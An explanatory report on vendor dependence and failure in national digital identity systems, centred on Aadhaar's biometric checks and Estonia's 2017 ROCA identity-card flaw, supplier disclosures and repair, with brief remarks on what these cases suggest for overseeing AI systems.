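# Vendor Dependence and Failure in National Digital Identity Systems, and What They Show About Overseeing AI

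## How a national identity system works and where it can fail

A national identity system is the set of registers, credentials and checking services a state uses to establish who a person is. People rely on it to open a bank account, draw a pension, collect subsidised food or see a doctor. Over 130 countries use biometrics, the automated recognition of people by fingerprint, iris or face, to make sure nobody receives two identities, according to the World Bank's *About This Primer*. The largest system, India's Aadhaar, gives each resident a number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Digital India, a government programme, reports about 1.34 billion current holders. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, handles around 100 million identity checks a day and is preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar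 infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

Klaaren (2026), in *Digital public infrastructure across Africa*, separates three functions of a national identity system. Enrolment records a person for the first time. Authentication checks, each later time, that someone is who they claim to be. Authorisation determines which services that person may have. The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because a woman who leaves a ration shop without food may have failed the fingerprint check, or passed it but not been on the list of people entitled to food.

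### Enrolment and the duplicate check

Suppose a 60-year-old farm labourer applies for an identity. A clerk at a registration centre, who may work for the state or for a contractor, enters her name, date of birth and address, and captures her fingerprints, irises and face. The clerk also asks for proof of who she is, which many poor and rural people don't have. The World Bank's *Proofing identity claims* describes several ways around this. India accepted any of 18 documents as proof of identity, and let an approved "introducer", such as a teacher or postal worker, vouch for people without papers. Malawi scored each kind of document and required a minimum total. Introducers help only people who can reach one. People who cannot get past this stage leave little trace, because later statistics cover only those already enrolled.

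The system next checks that she is not already registered. Software from a biometric supplier converts each image into a template, a compact numerical description of its distinctive features, and compares it with every template on file. If the software finds a close match, a trained operator decides whether the two records belong to the same person. IDEMIA (2025), a large supplier of this technology, acknowledges a low probability that a system will mistake a new applicant for someone already registered. It calls this a "false duplicate" and says that an administrative inquiry normally follows.

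A duplicate check compares each new applicant with everyone on the register, so even a low error rate per comparison can produce many false matches. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, and the register held 100 million people, each new applicant would match about 10,000 strangers. A duplicate check therefore has to be far stricter than a check of one person against one record, so large systems usually combine prints from several fingers with iris or face scans.

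### Keys, certificates and the companies behind a card

Once the duplicate check clears her, the state agency opens a record and issues a number, a card or both. If she has only a number, as in Aadhaar, she usually proves her identity with a biometric scan or a code sent to her phone. A smart card such as Estonia's uses cryptography instead.

The chip on the Estonian card holds two secret keys, one for logging in and one for signing documents, according to a University of Tartu course. A key is a very large number. Each secret, or private, key has a matching public key that anyone may see. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key produced a given signature, but working out the private key from the public one should be infeasible. When the labourer logs in to her bank, the bank sends her card a new piece of data, she types a PIN, the chip signs the data, and the bank checks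 the signature. The private key never leaves the chip in readable form.

This shows the bank that the right key is present, but not whose key it is. A certificate, which is a signed electronic statement, ties the key on the card to a person. According to RIA's *Estonian electronic identity ecosystem* (2025), an overview from the country's Information System Authority, services must confirm on every use that the certificate is still valid. A certificate can be suspended, which switches it off temporarily, or revoked, which cancels it for good. Either one stops the card from working online, but the physical card is unchanged.

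Many organisations stand behind that login. In Estonia the Police and Border Guard Board issues the card and signs the contracts. A chip maker supplies the processor. Thales took over card production from IDEMIA in November 2025, under an eight-year contract that covers the documents' full life, according to Thales' *Estonia raises the bar for secure digital identity in Europe*. The Belgian company Zetes creates the certificates for the new cards under a ten-year contract, according to Biometric Update's *Estonia picks Zetes as digital ID electronic certificate provider*. SK ID Solutions, which a group of banks and telecom companies founded in 2001, manages the certificates on older cards. RIA develops the software that people use with the card and supervises the certificate issuers. Banks, clinics and ministries, known in the trade as relying parties, accept the result. They may also have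 to update their systems when a supplier changes. In *service providers need to prepare their IT systems* (2025), RIA warned that any service that failed to do so could not accept the new cards electronically.

India's chain is longer at the end where identities are checked. UIDAI's *Authentication Dashboard* (2026) lists 492 user agencies and 35 service agencies. User agencies are the banks, departments and companies that ask whether a person is who they claim to be. Service agencies pass those requests to the central register and return the answers. Some countries also keep the register on a private company's servers. The World Bank accepts outside hosting under strict conditions, including an independent security assessment and a guarantee that only the managing agency can access the data. For the labourer, one check at a ration shop succeeds only if the fingerprint reader, phone network,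 service agency and register all work within the same few seconds.

### From a similarity score to yes or no

Two captures of the same finger are never identical, so a fingerprint cannot be checked for an exact match as a password can. Instead, the matching software scores how similar the captures are, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a match. To measure the effect of a threshold, NIST, the US standards agency, runs millions of comparisons and sorts the scores into those from the same person and those from different people. The two sets overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. Raising it reduces false acceptances, in which an impostor passes the check, but increases false rejections, in which the genuine person fails it. Lowering it does the reverse. Better sensors, better software or cleaner images can reduce both kinds of error.

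NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government online services, set a much stricter limit on accepting impostors than on rejecting genuine users. An impostor may succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts, for every demographic group, while the target for false rejections is under 5%. The reasoning is that a genuine user can try again or use another method, so the guidelines require a non-biometric alternative in every case. A programme that copies the strict limit and omits the alternative gains the security benefit but leaves the genuine users it rejects without another way to prove their identity.

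In a hypothetical system where 100 million people each make one fingerprint check a month, a false rejection rate of 1% would produce a million false rejections a month. If these were all due to chance, such as a finger placed at an angle, a second attempt would clear 99% of them and a third would clear nearly all the rest.

In practice, failures are concentrated among certain groups. The World Bank names manual labourers, older people and people with disabilities among those whose fingerprints are hard to read. The same 1% average could instead come from a million people with worn fingers, who fail half the time, and 99 million others, who fail about once in 200 attempts. The table shows both cases after three attempts, and then after a fallback, such as a code sent to a phone or an official checking a photograph, that works for nine out of ten of the people who failed all three.

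| People still refused | If failures are pure luck | If failures cluster in one group |
|---|---|---|
| After one attempt | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| After two attempts | 10,000 | about 252,500 |
| After three attempts | 100 | about 125,000 |
| After the fallback | 10 | about 12,500 |

The average error rate is the same in both columns, but in the right-hand column almost everyone still at the counter after three attempts has worn fingers, and most of them will have the same trouble next month. Nine out of ten is probably generous if people with worn fingers are also less likely to own a phone. An operator cannot allow unlimited attempts, because each one also gives an impostor another chance. NIST requires a delay after a handful of consecutive failures.

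Real volumes are larger than those in the example. UIDAI recorded 2.31 billion Aadhaar authentications in November 2025 alone, though some of these used a face or a one-time code instead of a fingerprint. Totals like this one, which the agency publishes on its dashboard, don't measure how many genuine people the system refused or whether they eventually got what they came for.

### Security flaws, exclusions, outages and loss of control

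A *security flaw* is a weakness that could let someone pass as another person or forge a credential, even while the service appears to run normally. In 2017 Estonia learned that an attacker could in principle work out the private keys of many of its identity cards. A certificate issuer can also be the weak point. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for the Dutch government, and created hundreds of forged ones. As a result, even DigiNotar's genuine certificates were no longer trusted, and the company went bankrupt.

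*Wrongful exclusion*, or exclusion error, is the denial of a service or right to someone entitled to it. Causes include false rejections, false duplicates, missing documents and misspelt names. It can happen without any malfunction, because a system specified to have a 1% false rejection rate is working as specified when it turns away 1% of genuine people. Measuring it in India's food rations took field surveys because it affects scattered individuals, many of them poor.

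In an *outage*, by contrast, everyone loses the service at once and the operator hears about it within minutes. Klaaren points out that digital authentication has moved from many government desks to a central website or other electronic channel, which is fast until the connection fails.

The least visible failure is *loss of control over a supplier*, when a state can no longer run, inspect, repair or replace a system without a particular company. The system may still work normally from day to day. Nordhaug and Harris, of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open-source software for governments, say the problem includes long inflexible contracts, unexpected fees and proprietary knowledge of how the system works. They add that companies can discontinue or change a product unilaterally. Their organisation has an interest in the open-source alternative, but they also cite a 2018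 survey in which African identity authorities ranked supplier lock-in as their largest concern. Biometrics makes the problem worse because templates mostly work only with the algorithm that made them. A new supplier therefore has to rebuild every template from the original images, and a state that cannot get those images would have to call its population back to the registration centres.

Revoking certificates closes a security hole but also immediately locks out everyone who depends on them. RIA therefore advises every electronic service to accept at least two kinds of digital ID, so that people can switch if one goes down. This is sound advice and protects against problems such as a faulty chip, but it does much less if the trouble is at a company that maintains the certificates for both kinds. According to RIA's own overview, compiled in the summer of 2025, a single company, SK ID Solutions,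 maintained the certificates for all three kinds in use in Estonia.

### Where AI comes in

An AI decision layer is software that applies a learned model to identity records to match, flag, score or make decisions about people. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Three uses need to be considered separately because they fail in different ways.

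*Matching* is the most established. UIDAI calls its face authentication "AI based" and says pensioners used it for nearly 60% of the digital life certificates generated in November 2025. These certificates prove that a pensioner is still alive. Everything above about thresholds applies to matching.

*Flagging* software searches records for signs of fraud, duplication or error, and either passes a list to officials or triggers an action directly. Business Standard's *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day* (2026) reported that the ten-year plan for Aadhaar includes AI-based fraud detection. A flag is harder to contest than a failed fingerprint check because the person is not at a counter when it happens, may not learn of it for months, and has no obvious way to show that the suspicion was mistaken.

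*Assistants and agents* act on a person's behalf. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents* that UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, expects that people may delegate authentication to AI agents. If they do, the check has to establish who the person is and whether they authorised that agent to perform that specific act.

Officials and newspapers often use "AI" for both learned models and fixed rules. A program that flags any two records with the same address and date of birth follows a fixed rule, so it is not AI as defined here. An official can read a fixed rule to the person it flagged and correct it by editing a line. A learned model may have no such line, and finding out whether it treats some group badly means testing it on many cases. This distinction matters in West Bengal, where software flagged voters.

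### Oversight, contestability and emergency response

Oversight is the ability of a responsible body to see how a system performs and to make it change. An auditor who can read the logs but cannot order a lower threshold lacks the second part. The World Bank recommends an independent authority with easy access to audit logs, and reporting on why enrolments fail. Contestability is the ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it corrected in time to matter. For someone who depends on a monthly ration, a correction after three months comes too late, even if the procedure is fair. Emergency response is what an operator does between learning of a serious fault and restoring safe service. It cannot begin until the operator knows of the fault, so much depends on whether a supplier that finds out first has a duty to tell the operator.

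National identity systems could serve as a testbed for AI oversight because they have much in common with AI systems. They make more automated decisions about people than human staff could review individually. Private companies supply much of the technology and know more about it than the governments that buy it. Errors are probabilistic, fall unevenly across the population, and can leave someone without a meal or a vote. Unlike most AI deployments, identity systems also have decades of audits, court cases, field surveys and incident reports, from rich and poor countries, that show what regulators and operators did when things went wrong. The comparison may not hold, partly because many of the judgements now passing to AI have no right answer, unlike a fingerprint check.

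## The flaw in Estonia's identity cards and who was warned

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public and private services, sign documents with the same legal force as a handwritten signature, and vote over the internet. More than 98% of residents have a card and about two thirds of cardholders regularly use theirs online, according to Valtna-Dvořák (2020), in *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*. Doctors write 99% of prescriptions digitally, and voters cast about 30% of ballots online. The state can no longer offer some of its services except digitally. Anyone who obtained another person's private key could sign a contract in that person's name, and the signature would pass every check.

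Valtna-Dvořák's master's thesis is a detailed account of what people in Estonia knew in 2017. It draws on interviews that researchers at Tallinn University of Technology held in early 2018 with 41 people from ministries, state agencies and Estonian companies. RIA, the Information System Authority, commissioned the interviews. The list of organisations includes neither Infineon, which made the card's chip, nor Gemalto, which made the card, so the thesis describes those two companies mostly from the customer's point of view.

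Infineon, a German chip maker, made the chip and the software on it that generated the keys. Gemalto, a digital security company based in the Netherlands, made the cards and loaded each holder's details onto them. It had done this work since 2001, earlier under the name Trüb, according to ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects appeal of ID-card producer regarding public tender*. SK ID Solutions handled the certificates, the Police and Border Guard Board issued the cards, and RIA looked after the software and cyber security. The state bought the cards from Gemalto, so a warning from Infineon would normally have reached the state through Gemalto.

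### The fault in the chip

Researchers in the Czech Republic discovered that Infineon's chip did not generate its keys randomly enough, so someone with enough computing power could in principle work out a card's private key from its public key. The flaw became known as ROCA, short for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack", from the title of the researchers' paper. An attacker would not have needed the card itself, and the owner would not have noticed anything, as RIA's deputy head Margus Arm later told the journalist Airika Harrik.

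The University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022) cites an estimate that breaking one key would cost $20,000 on average and at most $40,000, mostly for rented computers. At the average price, breaking every vulnerable card would have cost about $15 billion, which made an attack on all of them unrealistic. But a foreign state or a well-funded criminal group could have afforded to break the key of one minister or company director.

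About 750,000 Estonian cards, all issued from October 2014 onwards, had the faulty chip, though press reports and officials gave figures between 740,000 and 800,000. The researchers estimated that at least a billion chips worldwide were vulnerable, in computers, passports, driving licences and access cards. Spain also switched off digital certificates on its identity cards, and a Spanish newspaper reported that over 17 million cards could be affected, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*. No one has reported an attacker using the flaw against an Estonian card.

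### Seven months of warnings

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017. Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees gave two dates for when Infineon told its customers, February and May, and the thesis does not settle which is right. Some of them also alleged that Infineon's largest customers, such as Google, were already replacing their cards in May. If either date is correct, Gemalto knew about the flaw at least three months before the Estonian state did.

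The next warning came from Austria, where a private company's card used the same kind of chip. EU law requires member states to tell each other about security breaches in electronic identification, but the notice Austria sent was so general that the Estonian experts who handled it did not think it concerned them. In June, Infineon's representative in Estonia wrongly denied that the Austrian problem had anything to do with the Estonian chips. The denial suggests that somebody in Estonia had wondered about a connection, and that the person best placed to confirm it gave false reassurance, knowingly or not.

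Gemalto may also have warned the state in June. Andreas Lehmann, the head of its local subsidiary Trüb Baltic, wrote on LinkedIn that November that he had informed the police board and RIA on 15 June. The state denies it.

The researchers sent the message that finally got through. They wrote to the general mailbox of CERT-EE, RIA's computer emergency team, late in the evening of 30 August, according to ERR News' *Ratas*, a November 2017 report. Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees credited personal contacts between RIA and the Czech academics, which they described as outside the usual channels. Gemalto's official notice reached Estonia on 31 August.

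The government told the public on 5 September. The researchers planned to publish on 30 October, after which anyone with the skill could try the attack, so Estonia had about two months to repair its cards or suspend their certificates. A clear warning on 15 June would have given it four and a half months, and one in February about eight.

Estonia then had little more success in warning others. It sent the other EU states a notice that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, rated as detailed and technical, but Spain, Slovakia and Poland, which also used the faulty chips, did not understand from it that they had a problem. Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees thought the notification system failed because it was designed for attacks or breakdowns that had already happened. ROCA was a weakness that nobody had yet exploited, and there was no procedure for reporting such a weakness. The failures on both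 sides suggest that the wording of a notice matters less than whether the recipient has someone who can connect a general description of a chip fault to its own citizens' cards.

### Gemalto's account and the state's

Lehmann's LinkedIn post described a warning that a software library on the Infineon chip "can generate keys weaker as expected". He suggested that the authorities had kept quiet because of the summer holidays and October's local elections, in which Estonians could vote online. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas replied that the state had received no such notice "either on June 15 or any earlier date". He added that the contract required Gemalto to send such warnings in a digitally signed document.

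The two accounts are closer than they sound. Arm said that Lehmann had given hints at best, and no direct information about a security risk. Lehmann may well have mentioned a problem to an official without the state ever receiving a notice in the form the contract required. In September 2018 the newspaper Postimees reported that the police board had learned of the flaw in June 2017. According to ERR News' *PPA say no to ID card compromise*, the board answered that it had evidence to the contrary. Gemalto also called the Postimees article inaccurate, though its complaint was about the leak of confidential talks.

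Even by Gemalto's own account, its conduct is hard to defend. A company that understood the flaw and had a contract specifying how to report it should have sent the signed document, but Gemalto did not do so until the day after the researchers wrote. One of the two explanations Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees offered was that Estonia, with 1.3 million people, was too small a customer for anyone to think about. This does not fit well with Gemalto's statement to IT Pro that only one of its national identity customers used the Infineon library, which means it had only one government to warn.

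The other, more serious explanation is that the companies wanted to keep the flaw secret. Security specialists generally prefer secrecy until a fix exists, because publicity also helps attackers. One interviewee suspected that the companies didn't tell governments because they expected governments to make the flaw public. That worry had some basis, since Estonia went public within a week of learning of the flaw, while the large companies were still silent. But it justified asking Estonia to keep the secret, not leaving it uninformed, because Estonia could not prepare a repair for a flaw it didn't know about.

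Relations between the police board and Gemalto were probably already poor. In April 2017 the board had signed a contract of about €40 million with Oberthur Technologies, later renamed Idemia, to make the cards from the end of 2018, and Gemalto challenged the tender in court. When the flaw became public, Gemalto was already due to be replaced.

The police board first sought about €1.5 million for the cost of dealing with the flaw. According to Postimees, under a draft settlement Gemalto would have paid half of the direct costs and dropped its case over the tender, and in return the board would have given up a claim over a smaller fault. The board ended the talks in September 2018, saying it no longer trusted Gemalto. Two weeks later it asked Harju County Court for a contractual penalty of €152 million, nearly four times the value of the five-year contract with Idemia. Gemalto (2018) said the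 decision had surprised it and that it had negotiated in good faith. It denied any breach, called the sum disproportionate and filed its own case, according to ERR News' *Former ID card manufacturer Gemalto files against PPA* (2018).

In 2021 Gemalto settled for €2.2 million, about 1.4% of the penalty the state had demanded, so no court ruled on what Gemalto had told officials in June 2017. Thales bought Gemalto in 2019 and took over Estonia's card production in 2025.

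### Keys made outside the chip

The €152 million claim concerned a different fault from ROCA. Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, had reported that fault to RIA in February 2017, the same month the Czech researchers wrote to Infineon.

Estonia's contract required each card's chip to generate its own private keys, which must never leave the chip. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that the card can't be used for legally binding signatures otherwise. When a key exists only inside one chip, signing with it requires that card and its PIN. But if a machine generates the key and copies it onto the card, another copy may exist, and anyone who has it can sign as the cardholder without either.

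Parsovs found the fault without access to the factory. Every card's certificate contains its public key, and Estonia kept the certificates in a public directory. Parsovs collected and compared them, and found two cards with the same public key. Two chips generating keys at random should never produce the same one, so something outside the chips had probably made the key and put it on both cards. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) describes several such cases, in which cardholders could have impersonated each other. Parsovs also found that a separate manufacturing error had damaged the public keys in some certificates, and in one case the damage allowed the private key to be fully recovered.

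RIA took nearly 18 months to confirm Parsovs's finding, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. The agency first had to deal with ROCA, and some months later it asked Cybernetica, an Estonian security company, to check his claim. Cybernetica and University of Tartu researchers then examined the public keys statistically. Different devices and programs leave recognisable patterns in the keys they make, and the patterns in the keys on 74,581 cards did not come from the cards' own chips. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica called the chance that the chips had made them "microscopic". RIA's director, Taimar Peterkop, said it had been very difficult to move forward with what the agency knew and that he had been losing sleep over it since that February.

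During those months the cards remained valid. By the time the authorities announced the finding in 2018, about 12,500 were still in use, and their holders got two weeks to replace them before the police board revoked the certificates. Most of the others had presumably expired, since a card lasts five years. The board found no sign of misuse, but Ansper doubted that any investigation could establish whether somebody had copied a key. (In reporting the court claim, ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* gave a figure of more than 700,000 cards, which is close to the number for ROCA and probably a mix-up.)

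Ansper thought the motive was probably speed, since a chip can take minutes or longer to generate its keys, while a separate machine does it quickly. The police board had updated the chips on the affected cards at its own offices, where Gemalto had set up the machines. Generating keys outside the chip appears to have stopped after 2014. Krista Aas, deputy head of the police board, said Cybernetica's analysis proved that the breach was deliberate. Gemalto denied that it had happened. The statistical evidence that keys were made outside the chip is very strong, but it gives little indication of who at the company decided to do this or why.

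### What the certificates and audits missed

After the discovery, the police board's own audit found that the board had not known how Gemalto was making the keys, although some of the machines stood in the board's offices. According to Parsovs, the practice went on for five years without any security audit detecting it. His doctoral thesis, *Estonian electronic identity card and its security challenges* (Parsovs, 2021), is a systematic study of the card's security problems since its introduction. It concludes that the card's security certification had been "just a formality". This let the state and its suppliers introduce new versions of the card quickly, but it also let flaws through.

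Arm replied that audits check whether an organisation meets its requirements, so they cannot find faults in the requirements themselves. That is fair in general but doesn't explain this case, because the contract contained a sound requirement and Gemalto broke it. An auditor who reads procedures and interviews staff will see that a rule exists, but discovering that the machines did something else required testing the cards they produced, as Parsovs did.

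Some of Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees had similar complaints about the European certification of identity products. One described a chain from a laboratory to the German cyber security agency and then the French one, and concluded that "actually there is nothing that protects us". The interviewees also pointed out that the issuing state bears the consequences when a certified card fails, and complained that certification is slow enough to delay a safer replacement. These officials had just lived through the crisis and had reason to blame a distant scheme, but certification does seem to have assured Estonia of something nobody had checked on the cards themselves.

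The state was poorly placed to check for itself. In 2009 the police board's technical staff moved to the interior ministry's IT centre, and neither body took charge of the card's technical development. According to one interviewee, officials began to realise only in 2013 that a private company, Trüb, was dictating it. RIA ended up with the responsibility because somebody had to take it. An official who took over the area at the end of 2014 found that "time had stopped". The supplier kept the same people for years while the state's side kept changing, so the company that sold Estonia's card held most of the institutional memory of it.

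Valtna-Dvořák judges that the contract, signed in 2010, was probably unfavourable to Estonia because the state's contractual and technical knowledge was out of date. Unlike the contract that replaced it, it set no penalty for a malfunctioning chip or for having to revoke certificates. Emergency law treated the identity card as a vital service but not its production, so Gemalto had no legal duties beyond the contract. The state did not audit the company until 2017, when the relationship was ending. One interviewee said that the state had seen no logs and had no idea what the company was doing.

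Better terms would have been of limited help, because somebody has to understand what a supplier discloses. Interviewees thought that in 2017 only one person working for the state could have grasped the danger of ROCA, and that person was busy with other things. Even if Gemalto had sent a properly signed technical notice in June, the state might still have been slow to act on it. Parsovs told Harrik that only a handful of people fully understand the card and that keeping it running takes up their time. He also questioned how well the state can supervise a system that it helps to develop.

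### Why outsiders found both faults

Czech academics found ROCA and a Tartu researcher found the keys made outside the chip, but the authorities also discovered a flaw themselves. They found it in 2012, and it affected every card issued in 2011. Parsovs considers it similar in scale to the 2017 flaw. The authorities kept the details from the public, and he could not obtain them even for his thesis. Arm argued that the 2012 flaw was less dangerous because an attacker would have needed the card itself, and that RIA prefers to fix a problem before announcing it. He also conceded that secrecy does not work in the long run, because researchers eventually find out.

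Secrecy of this kind makes it harder to learn from a failure. Parsovs found that the same or very similar incidents had recurred, which he attributed to poor investigation, and he recommended more openness in reporting them. As of 2021 he knew of no fundamental change in card production that would prevent a repeat of the key-making breach. He would prefer a technical design that stays secure even if the manufacturer is dishonest, for example by splitting the power to sign so that no single party ever holds a complete key, but he said this needs much more research. Arm said that RIA had not changed production much because every change affects users and the agency has to balance security and convenience.

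Outside researchers have continued to find faults. University of Tartu researchers discovered a critical error in the browser software that people use to sign with their cards, and RIA repaired it in early 2021 (RIA, 2021). The researchers' group page lists a 2014 work by Parsovs on how to generate card keys when the card issuer is malicious. Three years later, he reported that the cards' manufacturer had broken the rules.

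He could test his suspicion because the certificates were public. They would also have helped an attacker exploit ROCA, which required only a public key, so the government temporarily closed the certificate directory in September 2017. This made a large-scale attack harder, but it also stopped independent researchers from collecting new certificates from the directory to check how the manufacturer was making the keys.

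## How Estonia repaired its cards in 2017 and what has happened since

The Czech researchers' message reached RIA late on Wednesday 30 August 2017. RIA held its first meeting on Thursday, the technicians met on Friday, and the team worked through the weekend. By Monday morning they knew how they would make the repair, according to an interview Valtna-Dvořák analysed, and they expected it to take about two months.

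Until the repair was ready, the government could either suspend the certificates of every faulty card at once or leave the cards working. Suspending them would have removed the danger, but it would also have stopped about two thirds of the country's cards from working online. Valtna-Dvořák lists e-health systems, the tax and customs board, the government's document exchange and financial transactions among the things this would have disrupted. If the government left the cards working, it had to accept that somebody with enough money might log in or sign as an Estonian citizen.

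It chose to wait, and on 5 September it told the public. RIA's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) described the risk as theoretical and announced that the agency had restricted access to the database of public keys. ERR News (2017) reported that Urve Palo, the minister responsible for information technology, called the risk "great enough to take seriously, but not enough to cancel the cards".

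### A second method already on the chip

Replacing the cards would have been too slow. Cybernetica, which worked on the repair, estimated that it would take at least a year. The state would have had to choose a new chip, program and test it, get it certified and buy the cards. Police offices with few staff would then have had to hand them out.

The engineers therefore looked for a way to make the existing cards safe. The cards used RSA, in which the chip picks two large secret prime numbers and publishes their product, and the fault was in how the chip picked the primes. Longer RSA keys would not have helped, partly because the chip could not make keys of the length the engineers wanted. But the chip also supported elliptic curve cryptography, which does the same job with different mathematics and did not use the faulty routine. The cards could still generate their own keys this way, so their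 signatures would remain legally binding.

Cybernetica's engineers chose an elliptic curve mainly because operating systems and applications already supported it, passing over others that they thought had better security properties. The choice made sense with two months to go, because people could not have used a stronger key that their computers were unable to read.

Besides changing the card, the engineers rewrote the drivers that let each operating system communicate with it and built a new tool for encrypting files. Banks, hospitals and ministries had to update their own systems. Many had a head start because Mobile-ID, which lets people log in and sign with a phone's SIM card, had switched to elliptic curves some years earlier. Documents already signed were not at risk because Estonian digital signatures carry a time stamp, which could prove that someone had signed before the flaw became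 public.

Cardholders could repair their cards at home by downloading the newest ID-card software, putting the card in a reader and following the instructions. The state had used the same remote system before to replace certificates that contained coding errors. Cybernetica called distribution the main weak point, because nobody had designed the system to handle so many cards at once.

RIA's *ID-cards affected by the security risk can be renewed from November* (2017) set out the original renewal schedule on 28 September. People would be able to renew at home in November and December, and at police offices until the end of March. RIA would restrict unrenewed cards soon after renewal opened and revoke their certificates in April. It advised regular users to get Mobile-ID in October, before the rush.

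### The October election

Internet voting for the local elections was due to open on 5 October, long before the repair would be ready. On 6 September, the National Electoral Committee decided to go ahead with internet voting. The opposition Conservative People's Party (EKRE) went to court to demand a paper-only vote, arguing that the decision opened the elections to manipulation, according to ERR News' *EKRE challenges electoral committee's decision to allow e-voting*.

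The Supreme Court rejected the appeal and set a standard for acting on a known weakness. According to ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects EKRE's appeal of e-vote in upcoming elections*, the committee had to cancel online voting if the specific facts known at the time made it sufficiently likely that someone would exploit the weakness and cause harm. The mere possibility of harm was not enough. The committee also had to consider whether this could significantly affect the outcome, and to reconsider if the facts changed. If it later found that an attack had affected the results, it would have to annul them and hold a repeat vote.

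The court thought an attack on that scale unlikely because of the time and money it would take. *ID card security risk causes no changes in attitudes towards e-voting*, in The Baltic Times, reported that experts had put the cost of cracking every faulty card at about €60 billion, several times what the University of Tartu's estimate implies. The cost of swinging a single election was more relevant than either total, because Estonia was electing 79 separate councils and an attacker would have needed only enough keys to change the result in one. At the Tartu estimate of $20,000 a key, 50 forged votes in a small municipality would have cost about $1 million. Few people would pay that for a council seat, so I think the court's conclusion was reasonable, but the margin of safety was much smaller than the €60 billion estimate implied.

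Voters do not seem to have been put off voting online. They cast 186,034 votes that way, 31.7% of the total, up from 21.2% at the previous local elections in 2013, according to Cybernetica's *Record amount of i-votes given via updated internet voting software*.

### The first week of November

RIA released the update software on 25 October. By then it thought an attack more likely than it had in September, and it planned to suspend cards that had not been updated in the second week of November, according to RIA's *E-services are preparing for ID-card updating* (2017). Only a thousand people could update at once. RIA also advised health workers not to update yet, because some essential systems could not read the updated cards.

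The researchers published their full paper on Monday 30 October. Mass renewal began the next day and ran into technical problems at once. On Thursday the cabinet met for more than five hours and decided to suspend the cards at midnight on Friday 3 November, about a week earlier than planned. ERR News' *Government to suspend ID card certificates with security risk at midnight* reported the reasons. RIA's director, Taimar Peterkop, said the paper had shown that the flaw was easier to exploit than experts had believed. Malware to exploit it was already available, though nobody knew whether it worked. In Slovakia, hackers had offered a reward for breaking into the interior minister's card. Fewer than 40,000 Estonians had renewed by that evening, and Prime Minister Jüri Ratas apologised to those who had tried and failed because of the load on the system.

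RIA's *From Friday noon remote updating will only be available* (2017) then reserved online renewal until Monday morning for people who needed the card every day at work. A government statement on ID.ee (2017), the state's identity card website, put their number at about 35,000, including doctors, justice officials and civil registry staff. Eight days earlier, RIA had told health workers to wait, but now they had priority. The health minister, Jevgeni Ossinovski, warned that hospitals might have disruptions for some weeks.

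At midnight the police board suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Holders could no longer use them to log in to a bank or sign a document digitally, but the cards still worked as identity and travel documents and for collecting digital prescriptions at a pharmacy. This spared many patients who never went online from disruption.

The notices caused some confusion. The law required the Police and Border Guard Board to inform every holder of a suspended card, and it took until Monday to send all the messages. By then about 50,000 recipients had already renewed, and many asked the board what they had done wrong. RIA's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated* (2017) explains that about 120,000 of the suspended cards belonged to children, so parents were receiving warnings about cards that nobody used online. A copy of the board's English notice on an Estonian community website in Australia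 also gave the wrong date for the suspension, 3 October.

Renewals sped up after the cards stopped working. The total reached 120,000 by 6 November and about 180,000 by 9 November, four fifths of them remote. The police board extended its opening hours and set up temporary desks in shopping centres at weekends. By 8 December 327,000 people had renewed, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). When renewal closed at the end of March 2018 the total was 494,000, or 95% of the affected cards that people used electronically, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). On 1 April the state revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others. Most of their holders had not used them online for a year, but about 30,000 had done so at least once. RIA did not report how many of those 30,000 had switched to Mobile-ID, given up or missed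 the deadline.

### When it was right to wait

Waiting in September was defensible mainly because the government used the time to prepare a repair. Suspending the cards then would have left about half a million people who used them online with only Mobile-ID as a replacement for two months. The danger was limited because, until the paper came out, an attacker would have had to work out the method independently, obtain the victim's public key from a database that RIA had closed, and pay for the computing. People also knew about the flaw and could make their own arrangements.

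Waiting would have been wrong if there had been a single confirmed forgery or a cheap, public method of attack. It would also have been wrong without a repair on the way, because it would only have postponed the same shutdown while leaving people exposed. Keeping the flaw secret would have been worse still, since nobody could have taken precautions.

By these standards the government's weakest decision was its timing at the end of October. RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* (2017) shows that the agency knew on 16 October that the full findings would appear on the 30th. Yet mass renewal started the day after publication, and the plan was to suspend the remaining cards one or two weeks later. The cabinet brought the suspension forward, but for almost five days the attack method was public while about 760,000 vulnerable cards still worked. Suspending them on the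 day of publication would have been safer, although the hospitals were not ready and the update system was already struggling.

The government also relied heavily on the absence of known misuse. This was weaker evidence than it sounded, because a signature made with a stolen key looks genuine. *Estonian eID article* (2017), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, responded to the claim of no harm that this was "impossible to know for certain". It also traced how the official message changed from a "possible vulnerability" in September, to cards that "continue to be safe" in mid-October, to a decision to block them on 2 November. EDRi acknowledged that one could credibly argue Estonia had handled the matter better than some other countries.

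EDRi rightly criticized RIA's September advice, which urged regular users to renew but told people who never used their cards online that they did not necessarily have to. An attacker did not need the owner to use the card, so people who had never used theirs online were as exposed as those who used them every day. That was a strong reason for the state to suspend unused cards too, rather than leave the decision to their owners. The advice became sound only once the state had suspended every unrenewed card.

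### What made the repair possible

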